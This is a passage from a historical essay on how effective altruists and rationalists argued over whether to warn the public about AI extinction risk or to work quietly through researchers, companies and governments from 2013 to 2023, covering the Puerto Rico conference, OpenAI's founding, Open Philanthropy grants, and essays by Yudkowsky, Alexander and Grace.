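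The essay is about effective altruism and doesn't discuss AI, but its argument was easy to extend to AI. A commenter on Freitas-Groff's first post objected that alignment is harder to convey accurately to a newcomer than the case for other causes. Freitas-Groff accepted that it was difficult, but saw this as a reason to put more into explaining it, because the public would have to hear about the problem at some point if it was as big as it seemed.

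How much fidelity matters depends on what the audience is supposed to do. Someone who hopes to work on alignment needs the full argument, and a garbled version could waste years of their career. A voter deciding whether to support safety rules needs to understand much less. The claim that AI might cause human extinction fits into one sentence, which leaves a journalist little to cut, but what people should do about it is harder to compress. A reader who thinks the danger is robots that hate people might support a ban on military robots and believe that this solved the problem.

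Effective altruists came to cite the model often. A campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists later criticised it, while remaining broadly supportive, in *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*. One difficulty in applying it to AI is that journalists and film-makers would cover the subject anyway. Experts could protect their own words from distortion by refusing interviews, but this would not stop distorted ideas about AI from spreading.

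### Regulation that comes too soon

Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned MIRI's leaders in 2013 about the community they were trying to reach, raised a grantmaker's concerns about publicity. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority and warned that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good." Efforts to raise the profile of the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate press coverage, and he believed they already had to some degree. Such coverage could bring premature regulation.

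He used "premature" to mean that the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did much good. Regulating them would slow useful work and might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about how others might misuse AI, those people would want as much attention for the subject as possible, whether or not attention helped.

A year later, people similarly told Freitas-Groff that rules would restrict ethical developers and leave the field to bad ones. He noticed that opponents of almost any regulation say industry will move to a country with fewer rules, and he usually thought the regulation was worth passing anyway. But he found it at least plausible that AI was an exception.

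The argument assumes that alarmed legislators act quickly and that bad early rules are worse than none. But Karnofsky himself gave at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. Yudkowsky had argued that changing a majority's mind takes decades. If both were right, a campaign that waited until the time was clearly right for regulation could easily finish too late.

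Karnofsky thought that the risks had already received enough attention, some of it exaggerated, to make premature regulation "a live risk". He was therefore interested in funding institutions that would publish careful analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if they only argued against it for the foreseeable future. He did not conclude that everyone should keep quiet. His preference for this kind of public discussion mattered more than a forum comment would have, because he was speaking for the field's main funder. He does not mention turning down any campaign.

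### Losing the AI researchers

Karnofsky also feared that many researchers might become hostile to the whole subject if they opposed regulation and blamed it on people who talked about the risks. That would be a setback, because he wanted top AI researchers to take the lead in solving the technical problems.

Bostrom had described a related danger in 2011, which he called a signalling hazard. When a subject attracts crackpots, serious academics avoid it for fear of looking like crackpots too, and society loses their work. Publicity could make this worse if it attracted more crackpots.

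An apparent example appeared in the LessWrong thread of about 2017. A participant who claimed to be an AI researcher complained that people worried about extinction dominated discussions, lured talented people away from practical work and used weak arguments to justify activism that held back progress. The participant said researchers would listen when someone showed them working code for an AI that could plausibly cause a catastrophe by accident. The comments were posted from an account called "username2", and another participant pointed out that anyone could have written them. Even if genuine, they are an odd argument for the inside game, because much of the complaint was about people who approached researchers directly, and the writer asked them to stop wasting researchers' time.

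Better evidence suggested that researchers were less hostile than people feared. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni reported from his own survey that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Etzioni had never asked them that question. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers a similar question. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic.

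Karnofsky's team asked to speak to 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally supportive. A few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, and others may have been polite because the foundation was about to fund work in their field. The following year, Dewey (2017) reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that Open Philanthropy had found it easier than expected to reach common ground with researchers. The team's conversations took place after the exaggerated coverage that Karnofsky regretted, so the coverage had evidently not made many researchers unwilling to engage.

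In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms for AI safety*, Sharkey (2017) suggested changing the vocabulary instead of saying less. Sharkey argued that the term "AI risk" hindered constructive discussion, and that both researchers and policymakers would respond better to "AI accidents".

Freitas-Groff doubted that annoying some researchers would matter so much. He saw good reasons not to demand that AI development slow down, but he did not believe that public and official pressure for safety would do net harm, even if it angered some of the people under pressure. The disagreement was partly about whose cooperation counted most. If only AI researchers could make AI safe, it made sense to say little in public to keep their goodwill. But if companies would neglect safety until somebody made them take it seriously, pressure was justified even if it caused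 some ill will.

### Nothing yet to ask for

When Freitas-Groff summarised the answers to his question, the first reason he gave was that nobody could tell a legislature what to require, because nobody knew how to program an AI to be safe. People also told him that the problems lay almost entirely in the future, and that working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900. Autonomous weapons had prompted his question, but a post on the EA Forum had persuaded him that the effects were closer to ambiguous than he had thought.

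His posts are useful evidence of what people said at the time, though they record only what a handful of people told him. He reports practical reasons concerning timing, regulation and the state of research. He does not mention anyone citing the unilateralist's curse or saying that warnings would start an arms race.

The specialists agreed that they had no programme ready. At an effective altruism conference in Boston, Dafoe (2017) called for urgent research on strategy and expected that designing an effective global policy would take much work. He had written a paper with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn in 2016 on what good policy for superintelligence should achieve, but a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, stresses that the paper was not a policy proposal. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, said the foundation wasn't sure how to build a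 field of AI strategists or where to find people with the right skills.

Dewey planned to build up the research fields first. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if capable professionals had spent years criticising one another's work on transformative AI before it arrived than if it came as a surprise. A funder can at least measure whether a field is growing, even though nobody can rerun history to see which efforts help.

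Waiting for a policy makes most sense if public support can be raised quickly once the policy is ready, but campaigns usually take years to build. The comparison with 1900 implied a long wait, which Dewey was not counting on, since he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10 per cent. Freitas-Groff also thought advocates could already ask the main developers to coordinate more and governments to regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, and that institutions set up for these purposes might be useful later.

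In a comment on the EA Forum post *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, klevanoff tried to find a middle position. He or she accepted that ill-conceived early actions can make it harder to correct course later, and that ideally people would act only when nearly certain. But klevanoff considered near-certainty impractical, and thought people should "increasingly question the consensus around inaction" and decide how much uncertainty they could accept. Those who advised waiting had seldom said how much readiness would be enough.

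### First impressions and party politics

Several of these arguments assumed that a bad first impression is hard to undo. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* includes a simple model of this by Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which people vary in how much they know about a set of ideas and how favourably they feel towards them. Cotton-Barratt used it to warn that publicity that makes people aware of an idea without making them like it may win some supporters quickly, but can reduce the number who might eventually have been persuaded. Vaughan thought distorted coverage was especially likely to do this.

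Effective altruists sometimes call the effect "idea inoculation", by analogy with a vaccine, because someone who has met a weak version of an argument later resists the strong one. Advocates of caution relied on this effect, which sounds plausible, well before they had tested it on their own ideas. In *Effective outreach*, rsturrock (2021) was still proposing a randomised trial in which people would read strong arguments for effective altruism, weak ones or unrelated ones, and researchers would then measure how receptive they were.

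The argument also requires that people have no impression yet. That may have been roughly true of effective altruism in 2017, but it was hardly true of dangerous AI, which most people had seen in films. Experts who stayed silent left in place the impression people had got from those films.

The same fear applied on a larger scale to party politics. If one party adopted AI safety, the other might oppose it, and a cause that needed support from successive governments would lose it whenever the opposing party held power. People in the *MIRI strategy* thread had already pointed to carbon emissions as a warning. But climate change is an ambiguous example, because it also became a major public issue with laws, research budgets and treaties. Anyone who cites it against publicity has to show that obscurity would have achieved more.

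Freitas-Groff expected confrontational campaigns to cause polarisation, but not careful and friendly ones, and he thought the benefits of outreach could outweigh some polarisation and some poor explanations. Neither he nor his critics had data on AI, which surveys and experiments provided only some years later. The answers he received had moved him towards seeing why public outreach might be a bad idea, but had not persuaded him that it would do harm. He ended by conceding that direct outreach about superintelligence might not help, while still wondering whether people should do more to prepare for when superintelligence was near.

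## 2014 to 2021: working through researchers, companies and governments

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave people who worried about AI something they could hand to a professor or a chief executive. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought AI might improve very suddenly, and he described how even a harmless-sounding goal could then end in disaster. In one example, a factory's owners tell an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it turns the Earth into paperclips. Campos and Schiff point out that Bostrom drew on more than a decade of online discussion with MIRI's members. As an Oxford philosopher, though, he could reach people who would never have read these ideas on LessWrong.

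From 2014 to 2021, most effective altruists and rationalists who worked on extinction risk from AI tried to influence researchers, AI companies and governments. They had little contact with the press, and they had reasons to think their approach was working.

### A conference without reporters

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, hosted about 70 researchers and other experts in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the media out and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. DeepMind's three founders sat on the organising committee, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Participants discussed jobs and the prospects for human-level AI before the session on whether AI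 might rapidly improve itself, where Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke.

Tegmark (2015), the institute's president, wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the interesting question about AI was what people do about it. His answer was to get the world's leading AI researchers talking to one another, along with economists and lawyers.

After the conference the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories praised recent progress, thought AI might help end disease and poverty, and recommended research on making it beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They never mentioned extinction, coming closest when they wrote of avoiding "potential pitfalls", and they left superintelligence to an attached document on research topics.

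Such wording attracted a wide range of people. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories in its notice of 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 8,000. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who argued the following year that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Since Yudkowsky and Etzioni could both sign, readers could infer very little about what someone believed from their signature.

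Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy had paused its own inquiry into AI risk to wait for the conference, and afterwards could not tell whether the letter's signatories thought that losing control of AI was a problem worth researching. The team reasoned that the letter justified concern either way. If the signatories did think so, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously, and if they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it.

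The conference nevertheless helped to win over Karnofsky, who would direct most of the field's money. He had first heard the argument about AI in 2007 and had assumed that experts ignored it for good reasons. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that the reception of *Superintelligence* and reports from Puerto Rico had helped change his mind. He now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Nate Soares of MIRI also came to see the conference as a turning point, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*.

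### Terminators in the newspapers

Reporters had been illustrating AI risk with killer robots for some time. One reader collected 16 news stories about CSER's launch in 2012. Eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. In August 2014 the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex mocked this kind of coverage in *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*. A commenter defended the reporters, arguing that they had looked into the matter, found that only a few people, mostly outside mainstream academia, described AI as an existential risk, and reported exactly that.

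The open letter received the same treatment. The technology site CNET announced it under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, preserved by the Center for Genetics and Society. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed, and told Popular Science that the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped to write the letter, said its purpose was to calm the hysteria. He said one could worry about an AI takeover, "but it's not that big of a worry for us."

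Popular Science took the letter's organisers at their word. Its article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused other journalists of lying to their readers. Then Musk announced that he was giving the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and warned of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The writer added a correction admitting that the article had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Sensational reporters had exaggerated the letter, but this careful one had also misunderstood it, because the organisers had been so discreet. Effective altruists who feared that the media would distort their ideas seldom considered that their own reticence could also cause misunderstandings.

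The institute then tried to correct the picture. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, it explained that the worry was about AI with the wrong goals, not about robots, consciousness or malice. Such an AI could harm people without hating them, just as someone who builds a dam over an anthill doesn't hate ants. In *AI Journalism Goes Bad*, it complained that a writer had taken snippets of an interview with Russell out of context. Some AI researchers outside the two communities wanted their colleagues to take more initiative. In *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, a contribution to a conference panel, Kambhampati (2015) observed that researchers were mostly reacting to the coverage, so much of the public debate was about "stopping evil AI".

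### Advice to members

The Centre for Effective Altruism gave members advice on dealing with journalists that applied to every cause, including AI. It told them not to give interviews on the spot, to assume that a reporter might quote anything they said, and to ask the Centre for help. Anyone who agreed to an interview should prepare one to three points and rehearse them. Experienced interviewees said never to repeat a false claim to deny it, because the denial makes a good headline. They suggested answering a question about whether effective altruism is a cult by describing what its members do. 80,000 Hours similarly warned readers that a clumsy project in a small, young field could damage everyone else's reputation, and urged them to consult others before acting alone.

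Members could ignore this advice, but some went further than the Centre asked. *Revisiting EA's media policy* describes how residents of a hotel for effective altruists turned a journalist away at the front door. The article came out anyway, and the post's author thought the refusal had made it worse. The author later added that the recommendation to refuse had been based mostly on a colleague's own experience, and that the Centre had applied no pressure.

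In 2022, staff working on the movement's communications wrote in *EA will likely get more attention soon* that most effective altruist organisations had done "little or no pursuit of media coverage" for several years. They thought there had been good reasons for this policy, since talking to the press is only worth doing if it is done well, but admitted that the movement had missed chances to explain itself. A journalist replied that the movement had escaped scrutiny largely because few reporters had yet had a reason to look. Its members wrote so much on public websites that a hostile reporter could easily find something to quote.

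### How the warnings helped to start OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He thought it would then be good if someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, developed it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection made public largely because Musk later sued OpenAI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

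Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In an excerpt in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggests recruiting many of the top 50 or so people and running the project through a non-profit, so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to emails quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. OpenAI opened as a non-profit that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

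Warnings about AI clearly influenced OpenAI's founders. According to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Musk had spoken in Puerto Rico, where Ilya Sutskever, another founder, was also a guest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who shared the concern about extinction, attended OpenAI's founding dinner.

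Events therefore went much as people who feared a race had predicted, and anyone who had called for silence in 2013 could reasonably claim to have been right about the mechanism.

But the warnings that mattered reached Altman and Musk through a book by Bostrom, an academic philosopher, and through contact with him and his colleagues. Avoiding newspapers and protests could not have prevented this. Preventing it would have required Bostrom to publish nothing and nobody to invite billionaires to conferences, and hardly anyone was proposing that. A public campaign would have had the drawback of spreading the same idea to more investors, but those most likely to act on it had already heard it.

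Altman's reasoning also depended on his belief that nobody could stop AI. He might have believed this whatever the public thought, but in 2015 no organised group of voters was demanding limits, so he had little reason to doubt it. The insiders also had an interest in when the public heard from them. Altman and Musk had been discussing a public letter in favour of regulation, and in an email reproduced by The Decoder, Altman advised waiting for the new laboratory "to get going" before releasing it. He suspected that more people would be willing to support the letter once it was out, but his advice meant delaying a warning to governments to suit a company they might want to regulate.

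OpenAI's founding is better evidence against courting powerful insiders than against warning the public. But it is a single case, and the emails cannot show what Altman and Musk would have done if they had never heard of Bostrom. AI was improving quickly, Google was paying a lot for talent, and someone would probably have started a competitor for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Research money and a seat on the board

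When Musk gave $10 million, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so his gift was very large for the field. Open Philanthropy soon became a steadier source of funding. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017).

Seven months earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended eight times as much for OpenAI, $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee work on safety and governance. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the partnership mattered more than the money. It argues that if AI that transformed the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about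 once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and good basic research. The foundation also hoped that ties to a leading laboratory would make safety work more respectable and create better jobs in it.

The same document disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. For the people making decisions at the foundation, supporting public criticism of OpenAI would have meant criticising friends and relatives.

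Objections came within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), a critic calculated that the grant exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI had rich backers and did not seem to need the money, so the critic concluded that its real gain was approval from people known for caring about safety.

People still disagree about whether the grant did harm. Its opponents argue that it helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Campos and Schiff report the reply from the foundation's side that, without the grant, OpenAI would have raised money a little earlier or from someone else. If so, the grant did little to speed up AI, but it also gave the foundation little leverage, because OpenAI could easily replace the money. Karnofsky could still vote and try to persuade other directors until he left the board in 2021. Outsiders cannot tell what he changed,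 because directors deliberate in confidence.

Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team at some point, and with colleagues elsewhere they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Campos and Schiff credit with helping bring AI safety into mainstream academic research. Christiano also helped develop a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. This was among the most successful products of the safety teams, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract a mass audience. Research inside a company could thus make AI both safer and more profitable, and the profit paid for more powerful models.

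### Institutes and government jobs

Others prepared to advise governments. At Oxford, Allan Dafoe built a group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It studied how states and companies might manage advanced AI, and it trained young researchers. In 2021 it left the university and became independent. In Washington, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the American intelligence services.

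CSET's analysts wrote mainly about computer chips, skilled workers and China's AI industry, subjects that officials already wanted to understand. They said little about extinction, so officials could use their work without holding any opinion on superintelligence. In 2021 Matheny left for a senior post in the White House, and Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

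80,000 Hours helped steer people into AI safety research and AI policy, which it ranked among the most valuable careers it knew of. In 2019 it published a long guide for Americans who wanted to build expertise in AI policy. Open Philanthropy began recruiting for its own technology policy fellowship in 2021, and Politico later reported on fellows in Congress who had Open Philanthropy's backing.

Many people in these jobs hoped that in an AI emergency, officials would turn to advisers they already knew and accept drastic measures, as governments had during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials might not trust an adviser who had organised protests. The plan could work only if the emergency was obvious to officials and slow enough for them to act on. It also gave advisers a reason to keep quiet about their greatest fear until then, and a minister may doubt an adviser who calls a danger urgent after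 never having mentioned it.

### Gains and costs by 2021

The approach had done well by its own standards. In 2014 a few small institutes worked on the danger, and most AI researchers ignored it. By 2021 the leading laboratories employed safety teams, a large foundation supported the field, and people who took extinction seriously were advising the American government. A public campaign would probably not have achieved as much in the same time. Some of the progress was due to visible improvements in AI, which would have led researchers to pay more attention anyway.

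None of this had slowed the companies down. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei had left to found Anthropic, a third leading AI company whose founders feared what they were building. No government required developers to show that a powerful model was safe before releasing it.

Campos and Schiff compare this record with the career of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who had few resources. Spira talked regularly with employees of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's, but he also threatened the companies with hostile advertisements and demonstrations until they made the changes he wanted. People worried about AI had better access than Spira did, but they had no public following to threaten anyone with, so they could only hope that a company would choose caution when it was expensive.

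Campos and Schiff see other drawbacks to having so few supporters. The field relied on a handful of rich donors and would suffer if one was disgraced. Its members also befriended AI executives more readily than researchers who studied bias and surveillance, even though those researchers also wanted to restrain the companies. The resentment between the two groups would make it harder to form an alliance once the public began to pay attention.

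### Those who went to the public anyway

A few people wrote for general readers throughout this period. Tim Urban explained *Superintelligence* to a huge audience on his blog, Wait But Why, in 2015, and Karnofsky's team recommended his posts to newcomers, although it did not agree with everything in them. Tegmark wrote a popular book, *Life 3.0* (2017), Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), and Toby Ord ranked AI first among threats to humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). These writers wanted readers to understand the problem, and perhaps to work on it, but did not organise them to pressure companies or legislatures.

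Otto Barten thought the public needed to hear much more about extinction risk, and in 2021 he founded the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands to reduce that risk by informing public debate, chiefly through articles in ordinary newspapers. It was far smaller than CSET or OpenAI. It also began surveying readers before and after they saw such articles, which few of the people who had warned against publicity had ever tried.

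## 2022 to mid-2023: the first open calls to go public

In November 2021 Yudkowsky answered anonymous questions online about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. In the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's leaders had once relied on a small, able team to solve the problem, but they no longer expected any team to do so in time. Some of their readers began to ask why people who expected the end of the world weren't doing more to stop it.

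### Taking the pessimists at their word

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". His pessimism was real despite the April Fools' date. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and should aim to die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives. When p is tiny, doubling it adds about one unit of dignity, however small p is. By this measure people still had a reason to do useful work, without pretending that it would probably succeed.

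He did not think persuading people was the main difficulty. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic listened and stopped, he wrote, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He advised readers not to run through the streets wailing about doom, because others would come to associate the belief with people who could not control their emotions. But he refused to lie to keep people calm, and said he might as well speak plainly.

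A few days later a LessWrong user called lc published "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", which compared AI with Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences but doubts they would be enough, so it also tries to delay Iran through sanctions, sabotage and attempts to make nuclear scientists defect. It keeps trying even though Iran may eventually get a bomb, because every year without one is a gain. Many people on LessWrong thought advanced AI would be worse than an Iranian bomb and that alignment research was failing. Yet hardly any of them tried to talk DeepMind's researchers into stopping, and lc was surprised to learn that the idea was "quasi-taboo".

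lc had tried something similar, without the sabotage. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, was building large language models like OpenAI's and giving them away. Many of its members accepted the argument about extinction and carried on regardless. lc joined their online chat and argued politely with several of them for about an hour. Some admitted that publishing a particular technique had been a mistake, or that they had a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting work however dangerous it was. lc thought the conversation had helped but couldn't be sure, and wanted somebody to found an organisation that would hold many such conversations and measure the results.

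lc wanted to approach the few people building the most powerful AI rather than warn the public, and pointed out that they already knew how powerful it might become, so a warning could not alert them to its potential. Byrnes had defended MIRI's record against Wei Dai's criticism, but he wrote the leading objection to lc's proposal. He argued that activists who accuse researchers of hastening the apocalypse will only annoy them, and that the researchers will then ignore better arguments later. He wanted to treat the researchers as future allies. Another commenter argued that the researchers most likely to leave DeepMind over safety were the ones most worth keeping there.

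One reader had argued against this kind of outreach for years but now supported it. The reader had compared AI with climate change. Governments struggle to limit carbon emissions even though climate scientists agree about the danger, and they would find it harder still if the only recognised experts were oil engineers. The reader thought AI's only recognised experts were the people building it, and so had wanted to win over the industry first and postpone any call for a ban. The reader abandoned this plan because they now expected human-level AI around 2030 instead of 2040, and no longer assumed that a ban would become easier as the danger grew more obvious.

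Commenters disagreed about whether there had ever been a taboo. One had discussed such plans with people for five years without feeling inhibited, while another described an unwritten rule against offending powerful groups, which everyone obeyed without acknowledging it. Readers' votes gave the post nearly 650 points, which made one reader wonder whether the consensus against it had ever been real. People who privately doubt a consensus may go along with it because they think everyone else believes in it. The votes are fairly good evidence that something like this had happened on LessWrong.

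MIRI's leaders were not persuaded. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a follow-up to lc's post, quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that anyone who believed in policy should first win a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this would be much easier than stopping AI, so people would either gain experience by succeeding or lose their optimism by failing. The post's author replied that there was no time to do one before the other, and that nobody had told alignment researchers to solve an easier problem before anyone could begin on the hard one. One of MIRI's defenders answered that its researchers had done that, working on simplified mathematical puzzles first. But other people had not waited for those puzzles to be solved before they started work on alignment. Few people in either movement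 had ever tried to ban gain-of-function research, so the fact that it continued showed little about what a serious campaign could achieve.

### Alexander's case for staying friends

Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten, said that his readers' most common question about AI safety was why the movement didn't oppose AI companies. He answered it in August 2022 in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" The essay's opening section, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, imagines a world where oil executives and environmentalists belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. He thought AI was like that because two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Anthropic had just raised $580 million, mostly from effective altruists and rationalists.

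Alexander nevertheless advised against a campaign to shame the companies, because it would do the most harm to those that responded to it. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, less careful companies would overtake them. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a thirty-year delay could make alignment research good enough to convince even sceptics.

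He also listed what the movement would lose by turning against the AI companies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. They were listening to a proposal for common rules on publishing dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down near the end. Most people who might become safety researchers were students and academics who liked AI research, and they could come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He judged the case for what he called betrayal "pretty slim".

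The argument is strongest against public shaming, which a company can ignore. It is weaker against laws that would bind Facebook too, and Alexander took those more seriously. He considered a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives who distrust technology, and even rules that gave three large companies a monopoly if they went slowly. His main doubt was China. When he told policy specialists that a treaty sounded very hard, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point. But when he asked for their plan, they tended to say somebody else was working on it.

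His account of the companies' origins also weakened his case for trusting them. He thought OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, and that Anthropic would eventually build what it feared. If careful people kept founding companies that raced one another, keeping the careful companies ahead would do little for safety.

### Grace's answers

In December 2022, Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which collected and disputed the reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI. She noticed that people worried about extinction applied very different standards to different plans. They had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but when that failed, they dismissed getting many people to cooperate as unrealistic. Grace tentatively guessed that people should try to slow AI, and she believed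 the idea deserved far more thought than it had received.

Grace's most detailed answer concerned the arms race. In her model, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player does better by building, no matter what the other does. Grace then added a chance that building by either player would destroy everything, in which case each would lose 10 units. The table gives one player's average result.

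| What the two players do | No chance of doom | 50% chance of doom | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With Grace's payoffs, building is always the best choice if the chance of doom is below 45 per cent, and never the best choice if it is above 90 per cent. At 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. Grace had invented the payoffs and warned against reading much into them, but they show that "China will build it anyway" is not a complete argument for racing. Whether that argument works depends on how dangerous AI is, and the people who made it often thought AI very dangerous.

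In her second model, safety research also helps the rival. She gave unaligned AI only a 7 per cent chance of killing everyone and assumed that a player who worked wholly on safety would certainly lose the race. If a reckless rival got half the benefit of that work, working wholly on safety was still the better choice, because making the rival's AI safer mattered more than winning.

She had shorter answers to several other objections:

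- To people who said that no valuable technology can be stopped, she replied that caution had already slowed many, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. American regulators had kept trials of strep A vaccines on hold from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.
- Some doubted that a short delay was worth the effort. One extra year would give eight billion people a year each in which to do something useful, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020.
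- On the fear that ignorant officials would write bad rules, she observed that bad rules usually slow things down, and here slowness was the aim.
- She doubted that the public was beyond persuasion. She had discussed AI with taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, and found strangers easier to convince than intellectuals on Twitter.

Grace's point about bad rules shows how far the debate had moved since 2016, when Karnofsky feared that premature regulation would slow useful work. Grace was willing to accept that as long as dangerous work slowed too. Her answer doesn't address rules that push research to another country or into secrecy.

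Grace also objected to people calling any attempt to restrain their friends in the companies "defection". She argued that the researchers didn't want to die either. The median respondent in surveys of machine-learning researchers gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. If campaigning would damage the safety community's friendships, she argued, people outside that community could do it. Her list of possible actions went well beyond lc's quiet conversations and included opinion articles, television appearances and efforts to make dangerous research shameful. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI if that became necessary.

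Some readers who accepted most of her arguments still opposed a slowdown because of what they called an overhang. They argued that companies would keep acquiring better chips and methods during a pause, and could use them to build a much more powerful system in one step once it ended. This objection applies to a pause that stops only training, and it gives supporters a reason to want limits on computing power as well.

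### The disgrace of a donor

Between the two essays, effective altruism lost much of its standing with the public when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken up earning to give after meeting MacAskill as a student. FTX made him a billionaire and the most famous example of earning to give, the idea Vaughan had complained that journalists distorted. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had become a large source of money for work on existential risk within a few months of opening, and Bankman-Fried had led the investment in Anthropic. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

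The collapse damaged the movement's credibility. Effective altruists were asking people to trust their judgement about an unfamiliar danger on the strength of long chains of reasoning. Anyone who disliked the conclusion could now reply that the movement had failed to notice a fraud by one of its own donors. Sceptics could also present the fear of extinction as a rich man's hobby. Neither reply bears on whether AI is dangerous, but both matter to listeners who can't check the technical argument and have to judge the speaker instead.

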